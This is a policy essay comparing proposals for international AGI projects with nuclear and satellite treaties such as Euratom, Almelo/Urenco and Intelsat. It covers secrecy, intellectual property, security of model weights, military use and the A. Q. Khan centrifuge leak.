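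Bostrom worried that sharing code, science and possibly information about capabilities could make the AI race so close that no developer could win it while using a safety method that caused a delay or limited performance. Suppose one project is six months ahead of its nearest rival, and a thorough safety check of its new model would take four months. It can do the check and still finish first. If it has published its methods and the rival is only one month behind, it will lose its lead by doing the check. Its leaders may then skip it, especially if they believe the rival would. Openness about safety measures and goals doesn't have this drawback, and Bostrom thought it was probably good both now and later.

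His conclusion depends partly on whose interests count. People alive today may gain a great deal from getting advanced AI sooner, because some of them will otherwise die before it can cure their diseases. Someone who gives equal weight to all future generations will care less about a delay of ten years and more about avoiding a catastrophe that would leave no future generations.

The argument also depends on the leading project using its extra time for safety, when it could just as well use that time to build a more powerful model. If a rival can steal the weights, secrecy may not preserve the lead, but it will still keep out academics and journalists who might notice a problem.

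The strongest objection to secrecy is that it concentrates power. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) says people are justifiably afraid of leaving the creation of AGI, and the choice of its values, to a small group. In a secret government project, that group would be officials with security clearances. Voters and most of the legislature would not know how capable the system was or what the officials had instructed it to do.

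Secrecy also hides mistakes. OpenAI withdrew three of its mathematical manuscripts the day after releasing them, because a sign error in one affected two others, and it revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. The errors had remained after OpenAI prepared the manuscripts for release. A secret safety test would have far fewer readers to find its errors.

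Hastings-Woodhouse proposes ways to catch such errors inside a closed project. Staff would report the models' dangerous abilities to the project's leaders at regular intervals and whenever the computing power used for the models grew by a set amount. An engineer who thought the project was taking too much risk could object anonymously through a representative, and the project would have to resolve the complaint. Auditors would examine how the project managed its risks, and a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress could refuse to let the project train a new model.

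These measures would help, but they would catch mistakes more reliably than they would limit power, because everyone involved would work under one government. A project with several member governments would have auditors with different loyalties. Openness about goals would also help, and the project would lose little of its lead. The project could publish the instructions it gives the model and the rules on who may use the model without revealing how it trained the model.

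### Can a general-purpose model stay out of military work?

An AGI project can't do what CERN's founders did and choose a subject far from weapons. A model that plans deliveries for a hospital can also plan them for a brigade, and Astra has to find a software flaw before it can help anyone repair or exploit it. The project could refuse military contracts and train nothing to an army's specifications, but the finished model would still be good at military tasks.

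The remaining option is to control how people use the model. Several AI companies have tried this, but their limits on use have weakened under pressure from governments and the market.

OpenAI's usage policies prohibited "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company removed those words but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons or harm people. That December, it announced a partnership with Anduril, an American defence company, to improve systems that protect troops from drones.

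In 2018, after employees protested against a project that analysed drone footage for the US military, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped both promises in February 2025. Two of its executives argued that democracies should lead the development of AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security. This is a serious argument if rival states are putting AI into their own weapons, but it could justify almost any military use by a democracy.

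Anthropic's limits were narrower from the start. It supplied Claude to the US Department of Defense, including for classified work, but barred the department from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026, the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. In February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. The department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the US government had previously used for foreign suppliers, and Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

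OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of Trump's order. It said the agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that OpenAI would keep the models in the cloud under its own safety controls. Under that arrangement, the supplier can still change or restrict the model after the army starts using it. If the army ran its own copy of the weights on a closed network, the supplier could rely only on the contract.

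OpenAI and Google set their own rules, so they could change them without anyone else's agreement. Anthropic kept its rule, and its largest public customer stopped buying from it. A treaty like CERN's would be harder to change than a company policy. But an AGI project would depend on governments more than Anthropic does, because they would pay for it and might supply its computers and guards. A defence ministry that wanted the model could put pressure on the project through the government that funded it.

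Structured access would give such a project its best chance of detecting military use, because requests would pass through its own computers. Even then, it might not recognise which requests were military. An officer planning an attack could ask for the weight limits of bridges, the weather on a certain date and the fastest route for 200 lorries, but so could a relief agency. To tell them apart, the project would have to identify its users and record their requests. A member government would be reluctant to give that information to a project it shares with its rivals.

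## Treaties under which states share secrets

Several treaties since the 1950s have set rules for how governments share knowledge with their partners without publishing it. Euratom covers nuclear energy, the Treaty of Almelo covers machines for enriching uranium, and Intelsat, founded in 1964, ran communications satellites. Depending on the treaty, a member may receive the design of a machine, the machine without its design, or only the service the machine provides.

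### How Euratom collects and protects nuclear knowledge

Six countries signed the Euratom Treaty in 1957, and all 27 EU countries now belong to Euratom. Articles 12 to 29 of the treaty put the European Commission, the EU's executive, in charge of collecting nuclear knowledge and passing it on (European Union, *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community*, 2016).

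Members' rights are strongest for inventions that Euratom itself owns. Any government, company or person in the Community who can use such an invention effectively has a right to a non-exclusive licence. The Commission must supply the information the user needs, but it may charge a fee and require the user to keep it as a trade secret. If the two sides can't agree on terms, the EU's Court of Justice sets them.

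The Commission can also demand to see inventions that belong to others. Suppose a Belgian company applies for a patent on a new reactor fuel. Belgium must ask the company's permission to send the application to the Commission. If the company refuses, Belgium must still report within three months that the application exists. The Commission can then ask for the contents, and Belgium must hand them over within 18 months of the filing date, even without the company's consent. The Commission must keep them confidential.

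The 18-month limit makes this power weaker than it looks, because patent offices normally publish applications at about that time. The power matters more when a government has classified an application, since the public will not see it. Belgium would state what secrecy grade it wanted and for how long, and the Commission would pass the application to all the other members, which would have to protect it at that grade. However, a government that keeps an invention in its files without applying for a patent has no application to hand over.

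A company that needs someone else's invention for nuclear energy can ask for a compulsory licence. It must show that the development of nuclear energy in a member country requires the invention, that the owner ignored a request to meet that need, and that the company could meet the need itself. Unless the invention is specifically nuclear, the company must also wait until four years after the patent application. The owner can object that it has not had enough time, and receives full compensation if the licence is granted. If the owner agrees to arbitration, an arbitration committee decides the case. Otherwise the Commission asks the national government to grant the licence, and can go to the Court of Justice if the government refuses.

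Euratom also does its own research, and some results could harm a member's defence if they became public. If its scientists found a cheaper way to purify plutonium, the Commission would give the finding a provisional secrecy grade and send it at once to every member government. The governments would then have three months to ask for a higher grade, a lower one or none. The highest grade that any government requests applies, so France could keep the finding secret even if the other 26 wanted to publish it. Lowering the grade later would take a unanimous vote of the member governments in the Council.

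One member can therefore keep a result from the public, but not from the other members. Each member can still demand a licence for a classified invention that Euratom owns, for itself or for a company on its territory, if the user follows the security rules. ITER's members have no comparable power to classify the project's science.

The treaty also makes secrecy costly. A government that asks for a private inventor's patent to be classified is responsible for compensating the inventor. If an unpublished patent application leaks because a government sent it to the Commission, Euratom pays for the damage. A member must prosecute leaks within its jurisdiction if an affected member or the Commission asks.

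It is less clear how much governments and companies have used these provisions. The Euratom Council's *Regulation (Euratom) No 3* (1958) set working rules for the secrecy grades in the treaty's first year. The compulsory licences may have worked mainly as a threat, since an owner who expects to lose can negotiate a price first, and a company seeking a licence can settle to avoid a long wait and a court case. Governments accepted a duty to share under the treaty, but this does not prove that they shared much valuable knowledge because of it.

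### Joint secrets under the Treaty of Almelo

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands made a closer arrangement for a single technology, the gas centrifuge. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift outwards, leaving the gas near the centre with more of the lighter atoms, which split easily. Operators pass the gas through many centrifuges until it contains enough of the lighter atoms to fuel a power station. They can also continue the process with the same machines to make uranium for a bomb.

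The three governments signed the treaty in the Dutch town of Almelo on 4 March 1970, and it took effect in July 1971. They concluded a security agreement the same day so that they could exchange classified centrifuge data before the treaty took effect (Tractatenblad, *Interim Agreement between the Government of the Kingdom of the Netherlands*, 1970).

The main treaty, published by the Foreign and Commonwealth Office as *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (1971), provided for joint companies, which became Urenco. The member states may not exploit centrifuges commercially on their own. A government that wants to start a new commercial research programme must first offer it to the joint company, which has four months to accept. If the company declines, the government may go ahead, but it must offer the company the results before using them.

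Urenco owns the inventions from the joint work, whereas ITER's suppliers can keep theirs and license them. The three countries gave Urenco free licences to the centrifuge technology they already had. To make this fair, a group with one expert from each country was to judge how much each country's earlier inventions had contributed to the first joint plant. Urenco would then pay a royalty based on the value of the plants it built, with a share going to each government.

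The treaty's second annex creates a common system for classified information. It matches the secrecy grades of the three countries, so a British document marked "Secret" becomes "Geheim" in Germany and the Netherlands. The receiving country may not lower the grade without the sending country's consent. Each country applies its own security rules, which must meet an agreed minimum, and a national agency enforces them. A German engineer who wants to see classified equipment in Britain must have German clearance for the equipment's grade. The German agency must also vouch for the engineer in writing before the visit, and the hosts must know which subjects they may discuss.

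A joint committee, in which each government has one vote, must agree unanimously before anyone sends or licenses the technology outside the three countries.

The peaceful-use condition is narrower than ITER's. Members must ensure that nobody uses the technology to help a country without nuclear weapons acquire them, and that Urenco makes no weapons-grade uranium for bombs. The treaty does not mention other military uses, such as fuel for a submarine's reactor. Unlike ITER's Article 20, it provides for checks. Euratom and national authorities account for the uranium, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, has a role where a member has an agreement with it. Because these checks track uranium, they cannot detect a missing technical drawing.

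### How A. Q. Khan took the designs

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in Delft, started work in May 1972 at FDO, an engineering laboratory in Amsterdam. As a subcontractor, FDO helped develop centrifuges for Urenco. Expatica reports that by early 1976 Khan had left the Netherlands with secret centrifuge blueprints. He went on to direct Pakistan's enrichment programme, and his network later sold nuclear know-how to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

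The Dutch government commissioned a secret report on the affair in 1979. VPRO's *Atoomspion Khan stal veel geavanceerdere Nederlandse nucleaire technologie dan tot nu toe* (2005), which accompanied a Dutch radio programme, quotes the report's conclusion that Khan could have gathered everything FDO knew about centrifuges. When FDO needed some manufacturing reports in English, Khan offered to have his wife translate them and took them home, including some classified "confidential".

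Khan's work also covered the 4M, the most modern centrifuge at the time of the report. The investigators wrote only that he might have acquired its technology. VPRO argues that the annexes remove the doubt, because they list translating reports among his tasks on the 4M from 1975. Stop Wapenhandel, a Dutch group opposed to the arms trade, cites evidence from the trade magazine Nuclear Fuel that the 4M design reached Pakistan. It also names three models that people already assumed he had stolen, including the G-2. The G-2 was a German design, so Germany lost a secret through a Dutch subcontractor.

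Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO and a colleague of Khan's, said Khan asked him in 1975 to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. Veerman reported his suspicions and later lost his job. The Dutch government told parliament in 2022 that the country's whistleblowers' authority had found a probable link between his reporting and his job loss.

The Treaty of Almelo requires a government to inform its partners "without delay" even if it only suspects a leak. In January 1980, an MP asked in the British Parliament why the Dutch had waited four years to tell Britain. Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher replied that the Dutch were investigating, among other things, how far officials had understood the significance of what Khan was doing (Hansard, 1980). By March, the Dutch government had expressed deep regret (Hansard, 1980).

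The delay may have been deliberate. Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister in 1975, said decades later that he had been told that year that Khan was stealing secrets. Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request* reports his claim that the CIA asked the Dutch not to arrest Khan, so that it could follow him and learn more. This is one former minister's recollection, but if it is accurate, the Netherlands put a request from the United States, an ally that was not party to the treaty, ahead of its duty to its two treaty partners.

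Britain and Germany could do little about the leak. The treaty leaves it entirely to the country where a leak happened to investigate and prosecute, and the other members may only supply evidence and hear the outcome. In 1983 a Dutch court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison, but an appeal court overturned the conviction because of procedural mistakes. Euratom's members, by contrast, have a right to demand a prosecution, though in this case one would have come too late to protect the designs.

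Urenco may also have lost designs through a German supplier, MAN Technologien. Bruno Stemmler, a centrifuge expert who had worked there, told the magazine Nuclear Fuel in 1990 that on a visit to Iraq in 1988 he saw blueprints resembling Urenco's first centrifuge, according to Public Citizen, an American campaign group. The magazine reported that German investigators believed he and another former employee might have passed on the know-how. Stemmler said he had no idea how the blueprints got there.

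In both cases the suspects worked for suppliers, so a project that shares a complete design is no more secure than the least careful firm that holds it. Each added firm raises the risk. A firm with a 1 percent chance of leaking the design in any year has about a 10 percent chance of leaking it over ten years. If ten such firms hold the design, and their risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak over that period is about 63 percent. The members could reduce the risk by sending each firm only the drawings it needs, or by keeping the design from most of the people who use the machines.

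### Running centrifuges without learning how to make them

Urenco and its member governments chose the second method when France wanted centrifuges. By 2004 Urenco had two main companies, according to the European Commission's (2004) review of a proposed merger. One enriched uranium for customers, and the other, Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), designed and made centrifuges. Areva, a French nuclear company that wanted to replace its older enrichment plant, proposed to buy half of ETC.

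The four governments signed the Treaty of Cardiff in 2005. Its text, in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement between the Governments of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2007), requires them to ensure that owning shares in ETC gives nobody access to its classified information, although a company that buys half of a manufacturer can normally expect to see its designs. An official quoted by Sortir du nucléaire, a French anti-nuclear campaign group, said that Areva "won't learn how to build" the centrifuges even while setting up its plant. Urenco accepted the same restriction on the designs it had developed.

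In return, the treaty protects the users' supply. Urenco and Areva have a right to as many centrifuges as they certify they need, and ETC may not favour one customer or plant over another within the four countries. Without these rules, a company that could not make its own centrifuges would depend on ETC's goodwill. The governments must also help improvements made in the enrichment plants reach ETC, even though the users do not learn ETC's designs.

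A person must have clearance and a need to know to see anything graded confidential or higher. Citizens of other countries cannot see it unless the four governments agree. France, which already had nuclear weapons, promised not to let the new plants make weapons-grade uranium for bombs and to keep them under IAEA safeguards.

The arrangement creates three levels of access. ETC's engineers know how to make a centrifuge, Urenco and Areva know how to run one, and a power company that sends them uranium gets it back enriched without needing to know much about either. The power company is like someone who uses an AI model through structured access, except that it doesn't learn how to build a centrifuge from the enriched uranium, whereas a developer can use a model's answers to train a rival model.

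The separation is harder to maintain for the companies that run the centrifuges, because they have the machines on their own premises and could try to take one apart. The Treaty of Cardiff covers this by treating information contained in the equipment as classified, but the rule only works if guards and inspectors enforce it.

In 2011, the four governments extended the arrangement to new plants in the United States. Their treaty, the *Agreement between the Government of the United States of America* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 2012), limits ETC's technology there to "peaceful, non-explosive purposes". The United States may not pass the technology to any country outside the agreement. American law can classify data from ETC's centrifuges as Restricted Data, a category of nuclear secrets, even though the machines are European. The governments therefore had to write a special procedure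 to let ETC see that data. A project that puts its equipment in another country may need similar permission to see how the equipment performs.

### What Intelsat gave its members

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes Intelsat as a precedent for an AGI project. It describes how the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements in 1964 to run a global satellite system. Intelsat's members invested money and paid for the calls and broadcasts they sent. In return they received satellite service, a share of the profits, and free access to all inventions, technical data and information.

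Comsat, a private American company that Congress had created in 1962, managed the system. Telephone and telegraph companies owned half its shares and the general public owned the other half, while the President appointed three of its 15 directors. Comsat invited other companies to compete for contracts to develop the satellites. Companies from a member country could expect contracts in proportion to the country's investment only if their price and quality were competitive, so in practice the country with the strongest industry had an advantage.

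The voting rules gave the United States a veto but did not let it act alone on the most important matters. It began with 60.1 percent of the votes and could never fall below 50.5 percent. A decision on contracts also needed support from members with another 12.5 percent of the votes, or 8.5 percent if they had not agreed after 60 days. Comsat had ordered the first satellite before the members signed, so they had no say in some early choices.

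The treaty could give members free access to Intelsat's own technical data, but it couldn't make the US Department of Defense share what it knew with Intelsat. The Department and NASA had developed much of the early technology, and armed forces ran their own classified satellites. Intelsat had difficulty obtaining technical information from military systems because of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the American rules on exporting military technology.

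Europe built up a satellite industry. France and Germany launched a communications satellite on an American rocket in 1974, and the European Space Agency had its own launcher by 1979. In the 1980s Eutelsat, a European regional system, competed with Intelsat. Access to Intelsat's data may have helped, but European governments also funded their own satellite research, and Forethought does not measure how much each contributed. The United States had expected its technological lead to shrink, and it gave up some of its influence in new agreements that took effect in 1973. These capped its votes at 40 percent and transferred management from Comsat to Intelsat by 1979.

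### Comparing the three

| | Euratom | Almelo and Urenco | Intelsat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Six at first, 27 now | Three, with France joining the centrifuge maker under a separate treaty | The United States and a small group of partners at first; over 100 countries later |
| Trust between members | Enough to exchange classified patents, though a government can refuse some uses for defence reasons | High between governments, but only cleared people see the designs | Enough to share commercial technology, but not American military technology |
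| What members share | Information and licences | Designs within the joint company at first; later, machines without their designs | Satellite service, inventions and technical data |
| Known leaks | No well-known case | Centrifuge designs to Pakistan; a suspected leak to Iraq | No well-known case |

Urenco, the smallest group, had the worst known leak, but this does not mean that small groups are less secure. Its designs were worth more to a thief than most of what the other two organisations held. Intelsat also gave its technical data to every member, so an outsider had less reason to steal it.

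The absence of a known leak is weak evidence too, because governments can hide their failures. Dutch officials had evidence in 1979 that Khan had worked on the 4M, but their public report did not mention it, according to Kernenergie in Nederland, a website on Dutch nuclear power. The public learned of his work on the 4M in 2005. If Euratom or Intelsat had a similar failure, it could still be secret.

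All three organisations were set up successfully and lasted for decades. They show that governments can agree on common secrecy grades, and that a company can use a machine for years without being allowed to see its design. They are not evidence of how often governments have tried to share secrets and given up, or of how many such organisations would leak if there were fifty.

None of these treaties was designed for rival states. The three Almelo countries were all NATO allies. The United States kept the first Intelsat negotiations out of the UN partly because it feared that the Soviet Union would delay them, and the Soviet Union later set up its own satellite organisation. A project that included both the United States and China could copy the wording of these treaties, but it could not rely on the same trust between governments.

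Centrifuge designs also take a long time to turn into a weapon. After the theft, Khan still had to buy special materials, build thousands of machines and enrich the uranium. Export controls gave governments further chances to stop the programme, and VPRO describes a Dutch businessman whom courts convicted of supplying it illegally. Someone who stole a model's weights would need only enough computers to run it, and might already own them.

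## What proposals for a joint AGI project say about secrecy and ownership

Since 2023, researchers have proposed several international projects to build advanced AI. Most of these proposals would keep the most dangerous models under tight control. They are much vaguer about who would own the results, and few would limit their military use.

Two of the proposals date from 2023, when models were far weaker. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a Frontier AI Collaborative, which would buy or develop advanced AI and give many countries access to it, and an AI Safety Project modelled on CERN and ITER. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single guarded facility as the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. The consortium's members would ban everyone else from using more than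 about 10^24 calculations to train a model. Such limits go out of date quickly, and a treaty drafted in 2026 sets its own a thousand times higher.

The later proposals differ mainly in who would take part. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes that the EU and close partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada spend €30–35 billion over three years on trustworthy general-purpose AI. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) addresses "bridge powers", countries with good researchers and some computing power that are too small to keep up with the United States and China alone. Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025), writing for the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, discuss a joint international laboratory as a response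 to the risks of highly advanced AI.

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes leaving AGI development to companies and letting people and governments worldwide buy shares in them. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) has the most detailed terms and includes a draft treaty in plain English.

### What the projects would publish

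Ho and colleagues propose that the Safety Project publish what it learns about safety for use everywhere. Its members could own other inventions with commercial value, or license them cheaply, which would give governments a reason to join. Ho and colleagues cite CERN as a model for this.

Hausenloy and colleagues doubted that safety research could be shared safely. If the consortium found a way to make a small, well-understood model as capable as a large, opaque one, applying the same method to the largest existing models might make them much more powerful. The consortium would therefore vet its research before sharing it, even with researchers from its own member countries. Staff who broke their confidentiality agreements could go to prison, and they could not work on similar projects after leaving.

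The ban on similar work would address the problem of engineers taking their skills home, which ITER's annex does not cover. But the consortium would depend on each scientist's home country to enforce the ban, and the Chinese or American government would have little reason to prosecute a scientist who came home to join its own secret project.

Petropoulos and colleagues propose that researchers share information by default, and that hiding it without a clear security reason could end their programme. The institution would also tell the public about the capabilities and goals of its models, including those still in training. The exceptions are programmes in an upper security tier, such as some work on cybersecurity, which would almost always use in-house teams and involve very few outsiders.

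The institution's leaders would assign each programme to a tier after a three-month trial period. By then the leaders would know what the researchers planned to study, but not what they would find. A lower-tier programme might be spread among universities in ten countries before its researchers discovered something dangerous. Euratom's rules deal with this better because they grade each finding.

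Abecassis and colleagues suggest in their bridge-power plan that members could regularly share research findings with each other. They promise transparency in general terms, but their plan includes no duty to publish findings outside the membership. In Bostrom's model, the company would decide what to publish, subject to its host government's rules.

### Who would own the results

Abecassis and colleagues come closest to ITER's approach. They write that any agreement must protect the intellectual property participants already have and provide for sharing what they develop together. It must also cover jointly developed trade secrets, since leading AI laboratories rely on these more than on patents. ITER's members have already agreed, in an annex, on how to treat both existing and jointly developed intellectual property, so the partnership could start from that text.

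The proposals leave open how much each member would receive. All members might have the same licensing rights, as at ITER, or rights might depend on how much money, computing power, data or staff each contributes. The second arrangement rewards large contributors, but a small country might help pay for a model that its companies could use only on worse terms than their German or Japanese competitors get.

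In Petropoulos and colleagues' blueprint, the European institution would license some of its models and inventions to companies. A company that paid for a particular programme could receive part of the intellectual property in return. If a drug company gained rights in a protein-design model this way, and the model turned out to be good at designing toxins, the institution would want to restrict it. Petropoulos and colleagues do not say whether the company's rights or the institution's restrictions would prevail.

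Hausenloy and colleagues promise members an equitable share of the benefits but don't say who would own the technology. They expect the first benefits to be scientific, such as new medicines. The consortium would check these for safety, then share them with every member at little cost. Financial benefits would matter more once general-purpose models could do much of the work people are paid for.

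In Bostrom's model, a company owned by investors owns the technology. Some shares might carry one vote and others ten or a thousand. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares, while the company might reserve the others for founders or for citizens of countries that had agreed to rules on responsible AI. Governments could also invest, including rivals of the host country, perhaps up to 20 percent each.

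Bostrom argues that this would spread ownership more widely than an American government project. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to nearly 1, when one person has everything. If Americans, who are about 4.2 percent of the world's population, owned the project equally and nobody else owned any of it, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for share ownership worldwide is 0.90 to 0.92. The difference is small, and both distributions are extremely unequal.

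The company would pay its shareholders dividends but keep its methods secret, whereas ITER gives its members knowledge and no profits. China could own a fifth of the company without learning how to train the model. This makes it easier to include a rival, but only if the rival trusts the host country to respect its shares once they become extremely valuable. Bostrom hopes established property law will help, and suggests putting data centres in several countries so that no government could easily seize the whole company.

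### Who could hold the model

Petropoulos and colleagues propose that the institution decide how to release each model based on how dangerous it is. At first, it would publish its models for anyone to download. Once models became too risky for that, it would license their weights to qualified companies, which would help fund its research. It would offer only structured access to the most dangerous models.

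This progression is sensible, but the middle stage is weak because a thief could steal the weights from any of twenty licensed companies. A model that is too dangerous to publish is probably too dangerous to give to many companies, unless their security is as good as the institution's own.

The founders of the bridge-power partnership would choose between licensing their models, running them centrally and releasing them openly. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a short article about the plan, favours letting each country run the model itself. It compares training a model to writing a book, and running the model to printing copies. Countries would share the high cost of training, and each would then run the model as much as it needed.

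The comparison explains the economics well, but it leaves out security. To run the model independently, each country needs the weights, so ten members would have ten copies to guard. Having their own copies would protect members from being cut off by a foreign supplier, which is the plan's main purpose, but they would lose the ability to see how the others used the model.

Ho and colleagues expected that a joint project would have to limit the spread of its model weights. They also noted that safety researchers might copy a model, or learn enough from working on it to build another. They proposed matching each researcher's access to the task. A researcher testing whether a model will help with a crime can query it through a service. One who studies the model's internal workings needs the weights, but can often use an older and less sensitive model.

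### Forethought's draft treaty

Forethought, a research organisation, proposes a body called "Intelsat for AGI", after the satellite organisation. It describes the plan as unfinished and expects many of the details to be wrong, but the plan is definite on questions where the other proposals mostly list options.

The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the supply of advanced chips. Other countries, including China, and very large companies could join later. The organisation would hire one or more AI companies to develop AGI and would own the resulting intellectual property, including the models.

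Intelsat's members had free access to its inventions and technical data. The draft treaty gives member countries a share of the profits, a say in decisions and the right to buy advanced chips, but no right to the project's methods or weights. Forethought's 2025 report on Intelsat had suggested instead that a few founders have full access to the technology and later members have less. That would make a founder's membership more valuable, but nine governments would then hold the secrets. The draft treaty neither grants the founders this access nor rules it out.

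The draft also says little about the companies that would do the work. They would bring their own training methods, but the draft has no equivalent of ITER's rules on background property. If the organisation replaced one company with another, the first could claim that nobody else may use its methods, and the model might be hard to improve without them.

Releasing a model's weights, deploying a model, passing intellectual property to a company and other major decisions would require two-thirds of the votes. Votes would be proportional to equity. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Countries in good standing would share 10 percent, and later members could buy the remaining 23 percent in stages. The United States could therefore make ordinary decisions alone and block any major one.

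The United States might be able to make major decisions alone, even though they require a two-thirds majority, because shares owned by companies carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23 percent, only 77 percent of the equity could vote, and the American 52 percent would be 67.5 percent of the votes. The draft does not specify whether the two-thirds is counted from all the equity or only from voting shares. Forethought's outline of the plan avoids the problem by also requiring the consent of two-thirds of the founding members for major decisions, but the treaty text omits that condition.

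The outline contains another safeguard that the treaty text lacks. If the technology allows, the organisation would encrypt the weights and give each founder one part. Six of the nine founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them.

Splitting the weights among the founders could make them much harder to steal. Suppose each of nine founders has a 10 percent chance of losing what it holds to a spy, and these risks are independent. If every founder had a full copy, the chance of at least one theft would be about 61 percent. If a thief needed six of the nine parts, the chance of stealing enough of them would be less than one in 10,000. In practice the risks would not be independent, because a spy who found a flaw in one country's system might find the same flaw in the others.

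The split is mainly meant to stop the United States from taking over once the project has built AGI. But a data centre ordinarily has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and half of the project's computing power would be in the United States. A government that seized a data centre while the model was running might not need the other founders' parts. The outline therefore adds kill switches that the leaders of every founding country could use. These would stop the computers but would not help if someone had already copied the weights.

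The decryption rule also conflicts with the voting rule. The United States could veto a release in a vote, but six of the other founders could decrypt the weights without American consent, because the decryption rule counts countries and not shares.

Countries outside the organisation could buy access to some of its models through a service, and would receive some of the profits, if they were "in good standing". To qualify, a country must not have trained a model with more than 10^27 calculations without permission, or attacked a member, for instance by hacking it. Members would shut other countries out of all AI-related trade. These terms give a rival a reason to stay out of the race, but China might not accept a service that a body under American control could switch off.

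The draft treaty contains no duty to publish scientific results. It defines a "secure" model as one that nobody could steal, even with a state's resources, or realistically turn into an unsafe one. Since fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, the organisation probably could not release a powerful model and still meet this definition.

### What the proposals say about armies

Abecassis and colleagues expect their partnership to strengthen its members' armed forces. One reason they give for countries to build their own model is that defence planners should not rely on one they may lose the right to use. They point out that the licence for Llama, a family of models from the American company Meta, prohibits most military uses. A rule like CERN's ban on military work would defeat part of the project's purpose.

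Forethought's draft contains a promise not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty or to persecute people on its own soil. This would forbid an invasion, but not using the model to design missiles or plan a country's defence. The promise is one of the benefits for countries in good standing, so a country that lost its standing would also lose this protection.

In 2025, Forethought suggested that AI might one day monitor a shared model well enough to keep it out of military use. It also warned that the United States might refuse to share technology with such military value, and that export laws might prevent sharing even if it agreed. Both problems would be easier to solve in a smaller group, particularly one limited to the Five Eyes countries, which already share intelligence.

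Ho and colleagues considered excluding states that were likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes. But a project that excluded every country whose army wanted AI would have few members, and probably none of the leading countries. Governments could also offer access to the joint project's models in return for limits on military AI. Such a deal is closer to ITER's peaceful-use obligation, because it restrains governments as well as the laboratory.

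Bostrom warns that the host government may restrict sales of AI for military reasons. Foreign shareholders could then be barred from buying the best products of a company they partly own.

| Proposal | What it would publish | Who would own the results | Who could hold or use the model | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Safety findings | Members, or members get affordable licences | Many countries, with limits on moving the weights | Might exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes |
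| Hausenloy and colleagues | Results that pass a safety check | Silent | Only the consortium could develop advanced models; members share the benefits | Silent |
| Petropoulos and colleagues | Most research, except in the upper security tier | The institution licenses its work; private funders may get partial rights | Everyone, then licensed companies, then users of a service, as the danger rises | Silent |
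| Abecassis and colleagues | Findings shared among members; no duty to publish | Members share what they develop together | The founders decide | Expected as a benefit to members |
| Bostrom | The company decides | The company and its shareholders | Customers, if the host government allows it | The host government may restrict sales |
| Forethought | Silent on science; releasing weights needs two-thirds of the votes | The organisation | The organisation; others in good standing use a service | No ban, but a promise to respect sovereignty |

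### Would a joint project leak?

Bostrom doubts that a project could keep its secrets if its researchers and managers came from nearly 200 countries. Forethought concedes that even a project run by the smaller group of countries it proposes might be harder to secure than one run by the United States alone, because more people and governments would be involved.

Hausenloy and colleagues reply that large projects have kept secrets before. About 130,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the United States hid its nature from the public during the war. But it did not hide the project from the Soviet Union, whose spies included Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had come with the British team. The example therefore supports Bostrom's concern at least as much as it counters it.

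A country can belong to a joint AGI project without sending researchers to it. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that many countries could join a ban on development outside the project while only a few people worked on the most sensitive research. Petropoulos and colleagues would give full members access to the upper security tier and limit partial members to less sensitive research and products that run in the cloud. They would also let the institution suspend or expel a member that passed on technology without permission, which ITER cannot do.

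Whether a joint project is less secure also depends on the alternative. Forethought thinks a joint project could protect its secrets better than private companies do, because governments would help guard it. This is plausible for the model weights but less convincing for training methods, which the project's contractors would still know. Urenco lost its centrifuge designs through a contractor.

### Is "CERN for AI" the right name?

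Most of these projects would share few of CERN's rules. CERN must publish its results, may not work for armies and gives each member one vote. The institution that Petropoulos and colleagues propose would keep some research secret, sell licences and give more votes to countries that pay more. They think negotiating a treaty for it would take too long, so they want the EU to create it as a "joint undertaking", a type of public-private partnership under EU law. EuroHPC, a joint undertaking for supercomputers, was operating ten months after it was proposed.

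Forethought also considers the comparison with CERN limited because people will probably use AGI more for business than for science. It therefore offers Intelsat as another precedent, but does not claim that Intelsat is clearly a better model than CERN.

Petropoulos and colleagues say they cannot simply copy CERN's research structure. They borrow its shared funding, its different levels of membership and its ambition to bring excellent scientists together. The name "CERN for AI" is fair if the aim is to explain why countries should pool their money, but it could reasonably lead people to expect open results and no military work, and the blueprint guarantees neither. The legal form also matters, because every member state must accept a change to CERN's Convention, whereas the EU could amend the rules of a joint undertaking without the agreement of every government.

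### Should inspectors come first?

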